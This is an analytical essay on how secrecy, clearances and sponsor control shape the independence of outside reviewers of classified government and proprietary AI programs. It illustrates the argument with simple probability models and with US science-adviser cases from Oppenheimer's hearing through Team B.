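# Insider access and independence for reviewers of secret and proprietary programs

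## What outside reviewers of secret programs depend on

Governments and companies keep the workings of some programs secret. A defence ministry does not publish the design of a weapon, and an AI company holds back some of the tests behind its claim that a new model is safe. In an outside review, people who do not run the program, such as scientists, auditors, academics or retired officials, judge it and report on it, sometimes to the public and sometimes only to an official or a board. They can examine the evidence only if the agency or company that runs the program, called the sponsor, gives them access.

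### Why insiders are not enough

In open science, strangers do much of the checking. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security* counts openness among the basic tenets of science, while accepting that the US government must do some research in secret to keep it from adversaries. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for officials who decide what to classify, Arvin Quist expects more errors in classified work because any expert in the field can examine a published result, while a classified report reaches only a few readers, and possibly none of them knows the subject well enough to find a mistake. Quist also cites a 1972 law review article arguing that the only people who understand a complex new weapon often have a stake in it, so Congress may have to take their word.

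Quist gives the example of the British navy, which chose a gun-control system for its warships under strict secrecy in 1912 and 1913. It picked the inferior system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. One anecdote does not prove much, and Quist also gives a counterexample, the Manhattan Project, which compartmentalized its scientists' work and still built the bomb.

Companies have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, argues that publishing everything would not solve it, because some details would help criminals get around a model's safeguards and others need an expert to interpret them. A company's own statements are based on full access, but readers have reason to doubt them. Outsiders without a conflict of interest are easier to believe but often see too little to judge the risk.

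### Permission to look

In the United States, a reviewer of a secret government program must meet three conditions to see classified information under Executive Order 13526 of December 2009. An agency must find the reviewer eligible, and the reviewer must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

The finding of eligibility, usually called a clearance, is official permission to receive classified information up to a given level. Under a further rule, need-to-know, a cleared person sees a particular secret only if the responsible official, not the reviewer, judges that the task requires it. A clearance alone therefore gives a reviewer access to very little. Quist describes scientists in the same organisation, with equal clearances, who could not fully discuss their results with each other because one of them lacked the need to know.

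Access rules limit even the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees government secrecy. For an agency's most sensitive programs, the agency head may limit the office's access to its director alone. An agency can also ask the President to deny the office a category of information, and the office cannot see that information until the President decides.

The government can revoke a clearance, and the order creates no right that a person could enforce against the government in court. The Associated Press' *Pentagon revokes former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's access to classified information* (2026) reports a recent case. A few days later, the Associated Press reported that Kendall had announced a lawsuit to get his clearance restored. Kendall was a former official, not a reviewer, but a reviewer's clearance can be revoked in the same way.

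Companies cannot grant security clearances, so they use confidentiality agreements, in which reviewers promise to disclose what they learn only on agreed terms. The two most important clauses are a redaction right, which lets the sponsor remove information from the report before publication, and a publication veto, which lets the sponsor block the report entirely. Redaction can have nearly the same effect as a veto, because a sponsor that removes every figure behind a conclusion leaves readers with an unsupported claim. Readers can seldom check which clauses applied because, according to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

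Reviewers are independent when they can choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without losing pay, position or future access. They are access-dependent when their work cannot continue unless the sponsor keeps granting access, which can be true even of reviewers who are financially secure.

Deference means accepting the sponsor's account, or softening a criticism, beyond what the evidence warrants. It can be hard to distinguish from sensible trust, because the sponsor's staff often do know more. American court cases on classified records show the difficulty. Since 1974, judges have had the power to examine classified records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Quist reports that as of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a lower court's rejection of an agency's claim that documents were classified. Perhaps the agencies were nearly always right.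 But the judges explained that harm to national security is too speculative for a court to second-guess, and they could have accepted a wrong claim for the same reason. Capture is a lasting state in which a reviewer serves the interests of the party under review.

### Five things the sponsor decides

The sponsor exerts its influence through five decisions. Each has a close parallel in the standards for government auditors written by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The 2018 edition, since replaced by GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), lists circumstances that create a threat of undue influence over an auditor.

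| The sponsor decides | Invented example | Nearest item on GAO's list |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | A navy fills its torpedo review panel with retired torpedo officers. | Interference over assignment and appointment |
| What to show them | A chemical company opens the records of one plant out of six. | Interference in selecting the transactions to examine |
| What to ask them | An agency asks whether a surveillance tool works, but not whether it is legal. | Improper limits on the scope of the work |
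| What they may publish | A drug maker cuts the side-effect figures from the public version as trade secrets. | Authority to overrule auditors on a report's content |
| Whether to invite them back | A ministry thanks a critical panel and hires a different one next year. | Threat to replace the auditor over a disagreement |

Under GAO's standards, an auditor who faces one of these threats must remove it or reduce it to a level that a reasonable and informed outsider would accept. Some public auditors are also protected by laws that forbid the audited body to interfere with the scope, timing or content of their work. Invitations to review secret programs tend to include the same five powers. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

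Each of these powers has a legitimate use. Somebody has to pick the panel, no panel can read everything, and publishing some facts would do harm. The use of a power is therefore weak evidence that the sponsor distorted the report. Showing that the report would otherwise have been different requires comparing it with what a less restricted reviewer found or with what came out later.

### Finding flaws and reporting them

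In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986) restates and criticises the theory around this definition, and *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, counts the definition among the two most cited in the field. It is useful here because it separates discovering a problem from reporting it, and access may make a reviewer more likely to do the first but less likely to do the second.

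Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider working from public information finds 20% of serious flaws and reports all of them, while an insider with the sponsor's permission finds 80% and reports a share *s*. The public then learns of 20% of the flaws from the outsider and 0.8 × *s* from the insider, so the insider is more useful only if *s* exceeds 25%. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly if the insider's access is poorer than it looks. An insider who finds only 40% of the flaws must report more than half of them.

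Readers also have to interpret silence. Suppose that before any review there is a 30% chance that the program has a serious flaw, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. Write *d* for the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw. After a clean report, the chance that a flaw remains is

0.3 × (1 − *d* × *s*) ÷ (1 − 0.3 × *d* × *s*).

| Reviewer | Finds (*d*) | Reports (*s*) | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
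|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 100% | 26% |
| Insider who reports a quarter | 80% | 25% | 26% |
| Insider who reports half | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Insider who reports everything | 80% | 100% | 8% |

A clean report from the outsider barely lowers the reader's estimate of the risk from the starting 30%. One from the half-candid insider lowers it more, and on these numbers even a rather timid insider is worth having. But the reader does not know *s*. A reader who mistakes the half-candid insider for a fully candid one will believe the risk is 8% when it is 20%, and may approve a program as a result. Readers are unlikely to make the same mistake about the outsider, whose lack of access is obvious.

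The calculation treats every unreported flaw as unrepaired, but an insider may tell the sponsor privately and see the flaw fixed. If the half-candid insider got every withheld flaw repaired this way, the chance that one remained after a clean report would fall to about 7%. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Joel Primack recognized that advisers who speak out in public can lose the private influence that made their advice worth giving. Still, the reader of a clean report cannot tell whether the sponsor repaired a withheld flaw or ignored it.

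### The price of a harsh report

So far *s* has been a fixed number, but a reviewer who hopes to return chooses it case by case. Let *V* be the value to the reviewer of future access, *q* the probability that a harsh report would end it, and *B* the benefit the reviewer gets from publishing, including a clear conscience and a reputation for honesty. The reviewer publishes only if *B* exceeds *q* × *V*. If future access is worth 100 units and the reviewer sees a 30% chance of losing it, the reviewer withholds any finding that is worth less than 30 units to publish.

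A reviewer may hold back criticism without being threatened, because their own estimate of *q* is enough to deter them. A single story about a critic who was not asked back can raise that estimate across a whole profession. The condition also suggests that if *B* grows with the seriousness of a flaw while *q* stays the same, the reviewer will publish serious flaws and leave out moderate ones. If sponsors punish the most serious findings hardest, *q* rises too, and the pattern could reverse.

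DeAngelo's theory of auditors has the same structure. An auditor bids low to win a client and expects to earn the money back in later years, so it has something to lose if the client leaves. But a large firm caught pleasing one client would damage its reputation and risk losing all its others, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent. Simunic and Stein call the argument mechanistic and note that nobody had yet shown the learning curve it depends on.

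Some evidence suggests that concern for reputation can outweigh an auditor's dependence on large clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors treated their larger clients more cautiously. Among potentially distressed companies, larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. Larger clients in general also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that managers can use to make profits look better.

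Reputation restrains reviewers only to the extent that someone might find out what they did, so it would be rash to rely on it as much in secret programs. Anyone can look up who signed a clean audit of a company that collapsed a few months later, but when a reviewer of a classified program withholds a criticism, the proof is usually classified too.

### What the two models leave out

In both models, the reviewer knows of a flaw and decides whether to speak. Often, though, the reviewer has already come to see the matter as the sponsor's staff do, which scholars of banking call cultural capture. One source of this is what GAO calls the familiarity threat, the risk that a close or long relationship with the people under audit will make an auditor less objective. The risk is greatest for an embedded reviewer, an outsider who works inside the organisation with nearly the same access as its staff.

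The Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma* describes an experiment on highly experienced auditors. The researchers encouraged them to look at the facts from either the client's or their own firm's point of view, then put them under pressure. In one version, the client's managers asked the auditors to consider their corrections in light of merger talks. In another, the managers asked them to waive further changes and tied their future engagement to the merger's success. Client pressure affected even auditors this experienced. The second version fits the *q* × *V* condition well enough. The first carried no stated threat, and an auditor who has adopted the client's point of view may feel no pressure.

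A sponsor can bias a review before it begins by picking people who already admire the program. These reviewers have a perfect *s* because they report everything they find, but they find little. They are sincere, and no contract or email will show that anyone pressured them. Their past reports, if they have written any, are a better guide. If nobody on a panel has ever criticised a program of this kind, that is some evidence of how the sponsor chose its members.

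Reviewers also depend on the sponsor to show them the relevant evidence. The insider's 80% chance of finding a serious flaw holds only if the sponsor provides the files that matter. If the sponsor withholds enough of them that even a fully candid insider can find only 30% of serious flaws, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 23%, not the 8% that the insider and the reader both believe. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, and only at the highest of their four levels could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

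## American science advisers with clearances, 1949 to 1973

After the Second World War, American presidents and agencies took much of their scientific advice from professors and company scientists who held clearances, read secret files for a few days a month and then went back to their own laboratories. Most did not need the government's money, but they could not see the files without its permission, and a few suffered consequences for giving unwelcome advice.

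### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs, chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the diplomat George Kennan; General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber.

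All eight advised against the crash program. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, wrote that the country should never build the weapon, because nothing limited its power and its use would mean slaughtering civilians. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to build one. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

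Oppenheimer kept his clearance for almost four years, first as the committee's chairman and from 1952 as a consultant. In December 1953, the AEC suspended it and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, and the false account he had given security officers of a wartime approach about passing information to the Soviet Union. In one, the AEC alleged that he had continued to oppose the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

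Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing. In May 1954 a three-man board voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority called him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one of its reasons. On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result 4–1, one day before the clearance would have expired with his consultant's contract. McMillan (2018) recounts in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that they ruled "defects of character" made him unfit to be trusted with the nation's secrets. In November 1953 a former congressional aide had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, which McMillan overlooks in saying that nobody had ever accused him of betraying a secret. The board found nothing to support the aide's accusation.

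McMillan sees the case as the work of enemies who used deceit to drive Oppenheimer out of public service. The simpler claim that the government punished him for his advice is hard to square with the treatment of his colleagues. The other seven members at the October meeting had also opposed the crash program, and none of them lost a clearance over it. Rabi succeeded him as chairman, and DuBridge later became President Nixon's science adviser. But Oppenheimer's associations had not been enough to disqualify him either. The AEC reviewed his FBI file in 1947 and cleared him, with the agreement of Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner, who led the case against him as chairman in 1954. By 1954, the quarrel over the bomb and a personal feud with Strauss had intervened, and a stricter security order from President Eisenhower had given agencies a reason to reopen old files. Probably his past made him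 vulnerable, and his advice gave powerful people a motive to use it.

The timing supports this reading. Rabi told the board that if the AEC no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop consulting him. An agency worried only about secrets could have let the contract run out. But Oppenheimer had asked for the hearing, and the AEC owed him a decision.

The board had based its ruling partly on Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, but the majority of the commissioners wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion and that they gave it no weight. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the case conflates the two rulings and lists opposition to the bomb among the flaws the Commission found. The commissioners may have meant what they wrote, or they may have dropped the charge because it had outraged scientists.

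In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the AEC's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) attributes the decision to "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss, and the AEC's counsel had used documents that the defence could not see. Whitcomb (2022), reporting for Reuters, wrote that Granholm also suggested in the order that Oppenheimer's stand on the hydrogen bomb had led to the revocation. The unfair procedure does not establish the motive, though it is some evidence that the case against him was weak.

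### The panel on the supersonic transport

The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 brought scientists back into favour. Within weeks Eisenhower moved an existing group of advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members served part-time, and its chairman was the President's full-time science adviser. A decade later one of its members, Richard Garwin, clashed openly with the administration he was advising. Garwin was an IBM physicist who as a young man had designed the device used in the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test.

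The dispute was over the supersonic transport, a faster-than-sound airliner that the federal government had been paying to develop since 1963. Primack and von Hippel (1974) reconstructed the affair in *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advised the government and scientists who fought it. Their chapter *The Supersonic Transport* describes how far the design had moved away from President Kennedy's proposal. Kennedy's version weighed 350,000 pounds, and by the late 1960s Boeing's weighed 750,000. Its sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, had grown to 3.5 pounds per square foot during acceleration. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to close-range thunder.

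After taking office in January 1969, Nixon ordered a review of the supersonic transport program. A committee of officials from several departments, including DuBridge, now the science adviser, carried out part of it. DuBridge also convened a panel of outside experts under Garwin, and Nixon asked to see its report. By the spring both groups had reported unfavourably. The officials' environmental panel expected a very high percentage of people to find the sonic booms intolerable, and Garwin's panel recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support. In September Nixon announced that the program would continue so that the United States could go on leading the world in air transport.

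The administration kept both sets of papers from the public. Representative Henry Reuss, a Democrat from Wisconsin, obtained the officials' papers after about eight months, but the Garwin report stayed secret. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the program, although the panel had advised the government to end the program. That August William Magruder, who ran the project, told a Senate subcommittee that there was no evidence of significant harm to the environment, and that this was the considered opinion of the government's scientific advisers. In a 1972 article in *Science*, von Hippel and Primack compared Magruder's statement with the environmental panel's and called his extremely misleading.

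DuBridge changed his position under pressure. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance. A year later Senator William Proxmire asked each member of the officials' committee whether anything had changed their minds. The other officials had mostly kept silent in public, but when asked directly they answered truthfully that their views were substantially the same. DuBridge replied that he now shared the President's faith that American industry would solve the problems. When a congressman pressed him, he explained, "I am a soldier." Twenty years earlier, as a part-time adviser, he had signed the statement against the hydrogen bomb. In 1970 he was a full-time member of the President's staff, which probably explains much of the difference.

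Garwin did not volunteer either. Congressional committees invited him to testify after DuBridge mentioned the panel in public. He did not reveal what the report contained, and he documented his personal criticisms from public sources. He described how the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed its specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them, and calculated that one supersonic transport would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The aircraft's 125 decibels were 17 above the limit for ordinary jets, and 17 decibels is a factor of 50 in sound power. Garwin justified testifying by comparing himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve one as long as he does not use information from another.

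In December 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 against funding the program, and in March 1971 Congress ended it. The report came out too late to affect the decision. Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and a Sierra Club representative had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but a trial judge had dismissed the suit, ruling that the report belonged to the President. An appeals court reversed the dismissal on 13 April 1971. In *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, Chief Judge Bazelon (1971) held that the White House science office was an agency because it evaluated federal programs as well as advising the President, so the report was an agency record. The court did not order the report's release but told the trial judge to check whether an exemption applied, noting that one exemption protected advice and recommendations but generally not facts. Judge Wilkey, who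 agreed with the result, argued that officials need private advice and will get less frank advice if their advisers fear disclosure. The government released the report that August, before any further ruling, which made the lawsuit moot (Environmental Law Reporter, *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*, 1971).

Garwin's access probably mattered less to the outcome than this sequence suggests. The historian David Suisman credits the victory mainly to the sonic boom, and in *The Great Boomdoggle* he traces the opposition back to the early 1960s and the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg. Primack and von Hippel thought that perhaps the most effective scientist in the fight was William Shurcliff, a Massachusetts physicist who ran a citizens' league from home in the evenings. Shurcliff used only public information, as did Garwin in his testimony. Garwin's service as an adviser gave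 him expertise, and gave senators and reporters a reason to listen to him. He seems to have suffered little for testifying, since he remained on the President's committee until 1972.

### Missile defence and the bombing of North Vietnam

Garwin had already argued in public against Sentinel, a light system of missiles meant to stop a Chinese nuclear attack, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had announced in September 1967. In March 1968 Garwin and Bethe, who also advised the government, argued in *Scientific American* that the system would be futile as a defence of the population, because an attacker could overcome it with decoys and other cheap countermeasures.

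Bethe and Garwin first gave the argument as a talk in December 1967, and its passage through the Pentagon shows the sponsor's power over publication. Bethe later recalled spending ten days on the telephone urging officials to clear the talk, which John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, finally did himself on a Saturday. Garwin, however, remembered submitting the text for comment, not clearance, and getting guidance on what was classified about hydrogen weapons. Earlier that year McNamara had brought the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson about missile defence, and Foster was the only one who had not argued against deployment. So the official who cleared the article was one of the program's leading supporters. He may have let it through because blocking two famous physicists over a text without secrets would have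 caused more trouble than publishing it.

Officials had other ways to handle dissent. In March 1969 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told a Senate committee that he had discussed Nixon's revised system, Safeguard, with Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and longtime adviser. Two days later Panofsky testified that the two men had run into each other at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the deployment unwise. Packard later conceded that the administration had consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee three days after Nixon announced the decision.

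In 1970 Foster cited a secret report by a panel of scientists as support for expanding the system. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the senators that the panel had not supported the expansion. The Pentagon released the report a month after they testified. The panel had concluded that a more cost-effective way to defend American missile bases was possible.

In the summer of 1966 JASON, a group of academic scientists, wrote a secret report for the Defense Department on the bombing of North Vietnam. The scientists found that the bombing was not stopping the flow of support to the war in the South. They did not raise moral objections, though several had private qualms about the war. Defense Secretary McNamara attached their conclusions to an October memorandum in which he opposed heavier bombing, but President Johnson was not persuaded and the bombing went on.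 A second JASON study in December 1967 reached the same conclusion.

The scientists had also proposed an alternative, a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops and supplies moving south. The Pentagon built part of it, and it grew into a much larger system of sensors and air strikes. Science for the People, a movement of left-wing scientists, drew on 1972 interviews with JASON members and charged that the project had allowed the United States to keep devastating Indochina with fewer American casualties. One leader of the study told Primack and von Hippel that he had resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he said, convinced that the military would twist any advice it received.

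As far as the record shows, the JASON scientists did not soften their findings to please the Pentagon. McNamara received their candid report, but Congress and the public knew nothing of it until 1971, when Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND Corporation analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that quoted it. For those five years officials could defend the bombing without having to answer their own experts. The case is therefore weak evidence that deference affected the technical findings, but better evidence that it limited their scope. The scientists assessed whether the bombing worked, as they had been asked to, and did not address whether the country should be doing it.

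### The adviser's dilemma

Officials sometimes want a panel's prestige more than its opinion. If scientists refuse to serve, the government loses good advice, but if they serve in silence, their names may help to mislead the public. Primack and von Hippel called this the adviser's dilemma. Their chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma* discusses three arguments that advisers gave for keeping quiet.

Some advisers compared themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality. Primack and von Hippel replied that a lawyer serves one side of a dispute. If the comparison held, the executive branch would be the opponent of Congress and the public, and it would have hired nearly all the lawyers. They thought an adviser's duty was closer to that of a public health officer, whose first concern is everyone's welfare. Garwin, however, had used the lawyer comparison to defend speaking out, by counting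 Congress as a client too.

A second group argued that the President, elected by all the people, carries the responsibility, and that an adviser need only make sure the President is well informed. The authors mocked this as a theory of four-year elected dictatorship. In their view, ultimate responsibility lies with citizens, who cannot exercise it if officials hide the facts, and an adviser's special knowledge adds to the ordinary duties of a citizen. Their reply is stronger when officials deceive the public than when they state the facts fairly but disagree with the scientists, since the President may then have good reasons outside the panel's expertise.

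Others thought it hopeless for a lone scientist to fight the government. Primack and von Hippel could point to Shurcliff, who had fought and won. They conceded that a single statement or a signature on a petition would usually do nothing but annoy officials. A scientist had to be ready for a long campaign, possibly against the agency that paid for his research.

They also claimed that advisers overrate what they will achieve later by staying inside. People in politics, they wrote, often have to cut their hopes by an order of magnitude once a real fight begins. An adviser deciding whether to speak out therefore weighs a realistic estimate of influence today against an optimistic estimate of influence later. In the condition *B* > *q* × *V* from the previous section, this means setting *V* too high. Suppose that going public has a 5% chance of changing today's decision and a 30% chance of ending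 the adviser's access. An adviser who expects to sway one future decision from the inside calculates an expected loss of 0.3 of a decision and keeps quiet. If the true expectation is a tenth as large, the loss is 0.03, which is less than the expected gain of 0.05 from speaking out. They offered this claim as an observation about human nature and did not measure it. Some advisers may overrate the effect of a public protest just as badly.

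They proposed that an adviser should tell the public about any government policy or practice that may threaten public health and welfare, and should speak out when officials damage a public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. Professional bodies were teaching something quite different. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America told its members to strictly follow any confidentiality rules set by the organisation they served, and to report only to the sponsor unless it authorised them to report to others.

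By the authors' own count, few advisers had followed the guidelines. The authors found two cases of advisers warning the public, both involving Garwin. Advisers had directly contradicted an official only after that official misused their names. The Food and Drug Administration ignored one National Academy of Sciences board's concerns about cyclamates, a kind of artificial sweetener, for almost fifteen years, and the board's members did not go public.

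| Adviser | Subject | How the adviser came to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Bethe and Garwin, 1967–68 | Missile defence | On their own initiative, with a text the Pentagon had cleared |
| Kenneth Pitzer, 1969 | Earthquake risk from underground nuclear tests | With the science adviser's permission to give personal views while the panel's report stayed secret |
| Panofsky, 1969 | Missile defence | At a Senate committee's invitation, after an official named him as a consultant |
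| Garwin, 1970 | Supersonic transport | At the invitation of Congress, using public sources |
| Drell and Goldberger, 1970 | Missile defence | By letter to the Senate, after an official misdescribed their panel's report |

In every case in the table, the adviser could point to a clearance from the Pentagon, a permission, an invitation or an official's misstatement, which made it easier to speak. These cases also suggest that members of Congress could ask advisers what they advised, as Proxmire did, a remedy that requires less courage from advisers than the guidelines do.

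The book is limited evidence about secret advice in general, because Primack and von Hippel chose issues that had become national debates. They reported that in every case officials had ignored or misrepresented important technical advice, and that public information and public activity had done more than confidential advice to settle the outcome. When officials quietly accept confidential advice, there is usually no national debate to study, so choosing cases this way almost guarantees the finding. Primack and von Hippel were also not neutral on the subject. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2021), in *Citizen Scientist*, trace the book to the student protests and activism that von Hippel encountered at Stanford and Berkeley between 1966 and 1970.

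The book itself describes a success for inside advice in the chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. In 1962 Garwin gave the President's committee copies of Rachel Carson's *New Yorker* articles on pesticides and urged it to investigate. The committee's panel called for an end to the use of long-lasting toxic pesticides, and President Kennedy published its report in May 1963 after asking the agencies to carry out its recommendations. However, the Agriculture Department had sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, while the panel was still objecting, and curbing commercial misuse took another decade of campaigning. Missile defence is a stronger example. From the late 1950s advisers privately helped persuade Eisenhower, and then Kennedy, not to deploy a system, and they did not lose that argument until 1967.

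Going public also often failed. Von Hippel and Primack admitted that they could as easily have listed cases in which scientists' protests had little effect. In *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, a later chapter of the book, they concluded that winning hard fights depended on good timing and on people's ability to see a danger to themselves. People could see that danger in sonic booms and in nuclear warheads in the suburbs, but they would not see it in a flaw in a distant missile's guidance. The public route is therefore weakest for the programs that officials can most easily keep secret.

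### What a clearance does to the person who holds it

The advisers described so far knew what they thought and worried about the consequences of saying it. Ellsberg thought secret information could also change what advisers were able to learn. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints a passage from his memoir *Secrets* in which he recalls warning Henry Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg said Kissinger would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances above top secret.

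Ellsberg predicted how access to secret information would affect Kissinger. At first Kissinger would be exhilarated, and then he would feel like a fool for having written about the same subjects without it. After about two weeks he would forget that he had ever lacked it, and would think that everyone who still did was a fool. It would take him two or three years to see that secret information is often wrong too. Meanwhile, when uncleared people spoke, he would ask himself what they would say if they knew what he knew. He could never answer that, so he would stop listening and treat them only as an audience to manage.

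If Ellsberg was right, a clearance can make a reviewer worse at finding flaws as well as less willing to report them. A reviewer who discounts every uncleared critic loses the help of outsiders who might catch an error. The evidence is Ellsberg's memory of a conversation, published more than thirty years later, though he said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. The science advisers' conduct suggests that the effect is not universal. Garwin held high clearances in 1962 when he carried a magazine writer's articles into the White House. Physicists and chemists may be less susceptible than analysts who rely on intelligence reports, because they do much of their work in the open, where an outsider's good argument can win.

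Clearances also bind people through loyalty and fear. Ellsberg, in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, argues that officials come to base their self-respect on having been trusted with secrets, so that losing every clearance amounts to "social death". His example is Oppenheimer, who is said never to have fully recovered psychologically. For at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's own trial ended in 1973, nearly all his former colleagues avoided being in the same room with him, because any sign that they did not condemn him could put their own clearances at risk. Ellsberg had leaked classified documents, which none of the advisers in the table had done, so an adviser who stayed within the rules could expect milder treatment. But an adviser deciding whether to speak might not have drawn that distinction.

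Francis Bator, a Harvard economist who had served on Johnson's White House staff, wrote to Kissinger on 8 July 1971, weeks after newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers. He had read that the White House planned to cut back on clearances, and this worried him. He asked the government to keep a large pool of outsiders cleared and to rely on need-to-know to protect secrets, so that the security office would judge only whether a person could be trusted to keep secrets. His letter is filed with Kissinger's reply, *Letter to Francis M. Bator from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971).

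Bator's main political point was that cancelling a clearance is harder than refusing one. To drop a critic who is already cleared, a new administration has to act against a named person, who may protest. If it has first shortened the list of cleared advisers, it need only decline to add people. Bator thought younger and middle-ranking experts would suffer most, because they could not telephone Kissinger and might never learn that someone had flagged their file.

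Bator was defending his own access, as a member of Kissinger's staff noted with some amusement in a covering memo. He also predicted abuse without giving an example. Kissinger sent a polite, noncommittal reply. Still, the problem Bator identified makes the history of advisers hard to interpret, because a scientist who never receives a clearance, or whom nobody invites, leaves little or no record. Oppenheimer's case left a charge sheet, a transcript and two votes, so historians can argue about the motive. The small number of known revocations is therefore poor evidence that officials seldom used access to reward and punish.

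Bator's postscript describes an innocent case of access shaping testimony. He was about to testify to a House subcommittee about British entry into the European Common Market, and had asked Kissinger's staff to brief him, partly from classified papers. Nobody had told him what to say, and he expected to argue against the protectionists. But an adviser who had friends on the staff and was likely to be helpful could arrange a briefing with a phone call.

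### The end of the President's committee

In January 1973, at the start of his second term, Nixon accepted the resignations that the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee had offered as a formality, and he did not replace them. A reorganisation plan that year also abolished the White House science office and gave its duties to the director of the National Science Foundation.

Many scientists took Nixon's closing of the committee as punishment for Garwin's testimony and for the advisers' resistance to missile defence and the Vietnam War. That is plausible, because the committee had become a source of hostile witnesses and Nixon, who had overruled it, was no longer getting much he wanted from it. But almost three years had passed since Garwin first testified, and Nixon had let him serve out his term. The same reorganisation plan also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space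 Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had opposed him on anything comparable. Nixon wanted a smaller staff, and the advisers' dissent probably made their office easy to close, but it is harder to show that he would have kept it if they had been quiet.

The new arrangement was weaker by the reasoning Kennedy gave when he created the White House science office in 1962. In a message quoted in Bazelon's opinion in the Garwin case, he explained that the National Science Foundation could not properly evaluate other agencies' programs because it was on the same level as they were. Nixon returned the job to the Foundation, where it stayed until Congress created a new White House science office in 1976.

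## Team B and the Pentagon's advisory boards

In 1976, the CIA let a group of outsiders read its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The group wrote a harsh report about the CIA and showed no sign of holding back. Its critics complained that the review's organizers had determined the result through their choice of reviewers.

### Who asked for Team B and who picked it

Every year the American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces in time for the new defence budget. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a part-time group of executives, retired officers and former officials, oversaw the agencies' work for the White House. By 1975 its members thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat. The three who examined the estimates for the board were Robert Galvin of Motorola, the physicist Edward Teller and John Foster, who had championed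 missile defence when he was the Pentagon's director of research.

That August the board's chairman proposed to President Ford that outsiders analyse the same data as the government's analysts to see whether the two groups reached the same conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted and had his staff review their own past estimates. The board's executive secretary later said the staff's review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the outsiders. Bush agreed in June 1976.

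Two of the three outside panels covered technical subjects, Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, covered Soviet strategic objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B. The government's own analysts were Team A.

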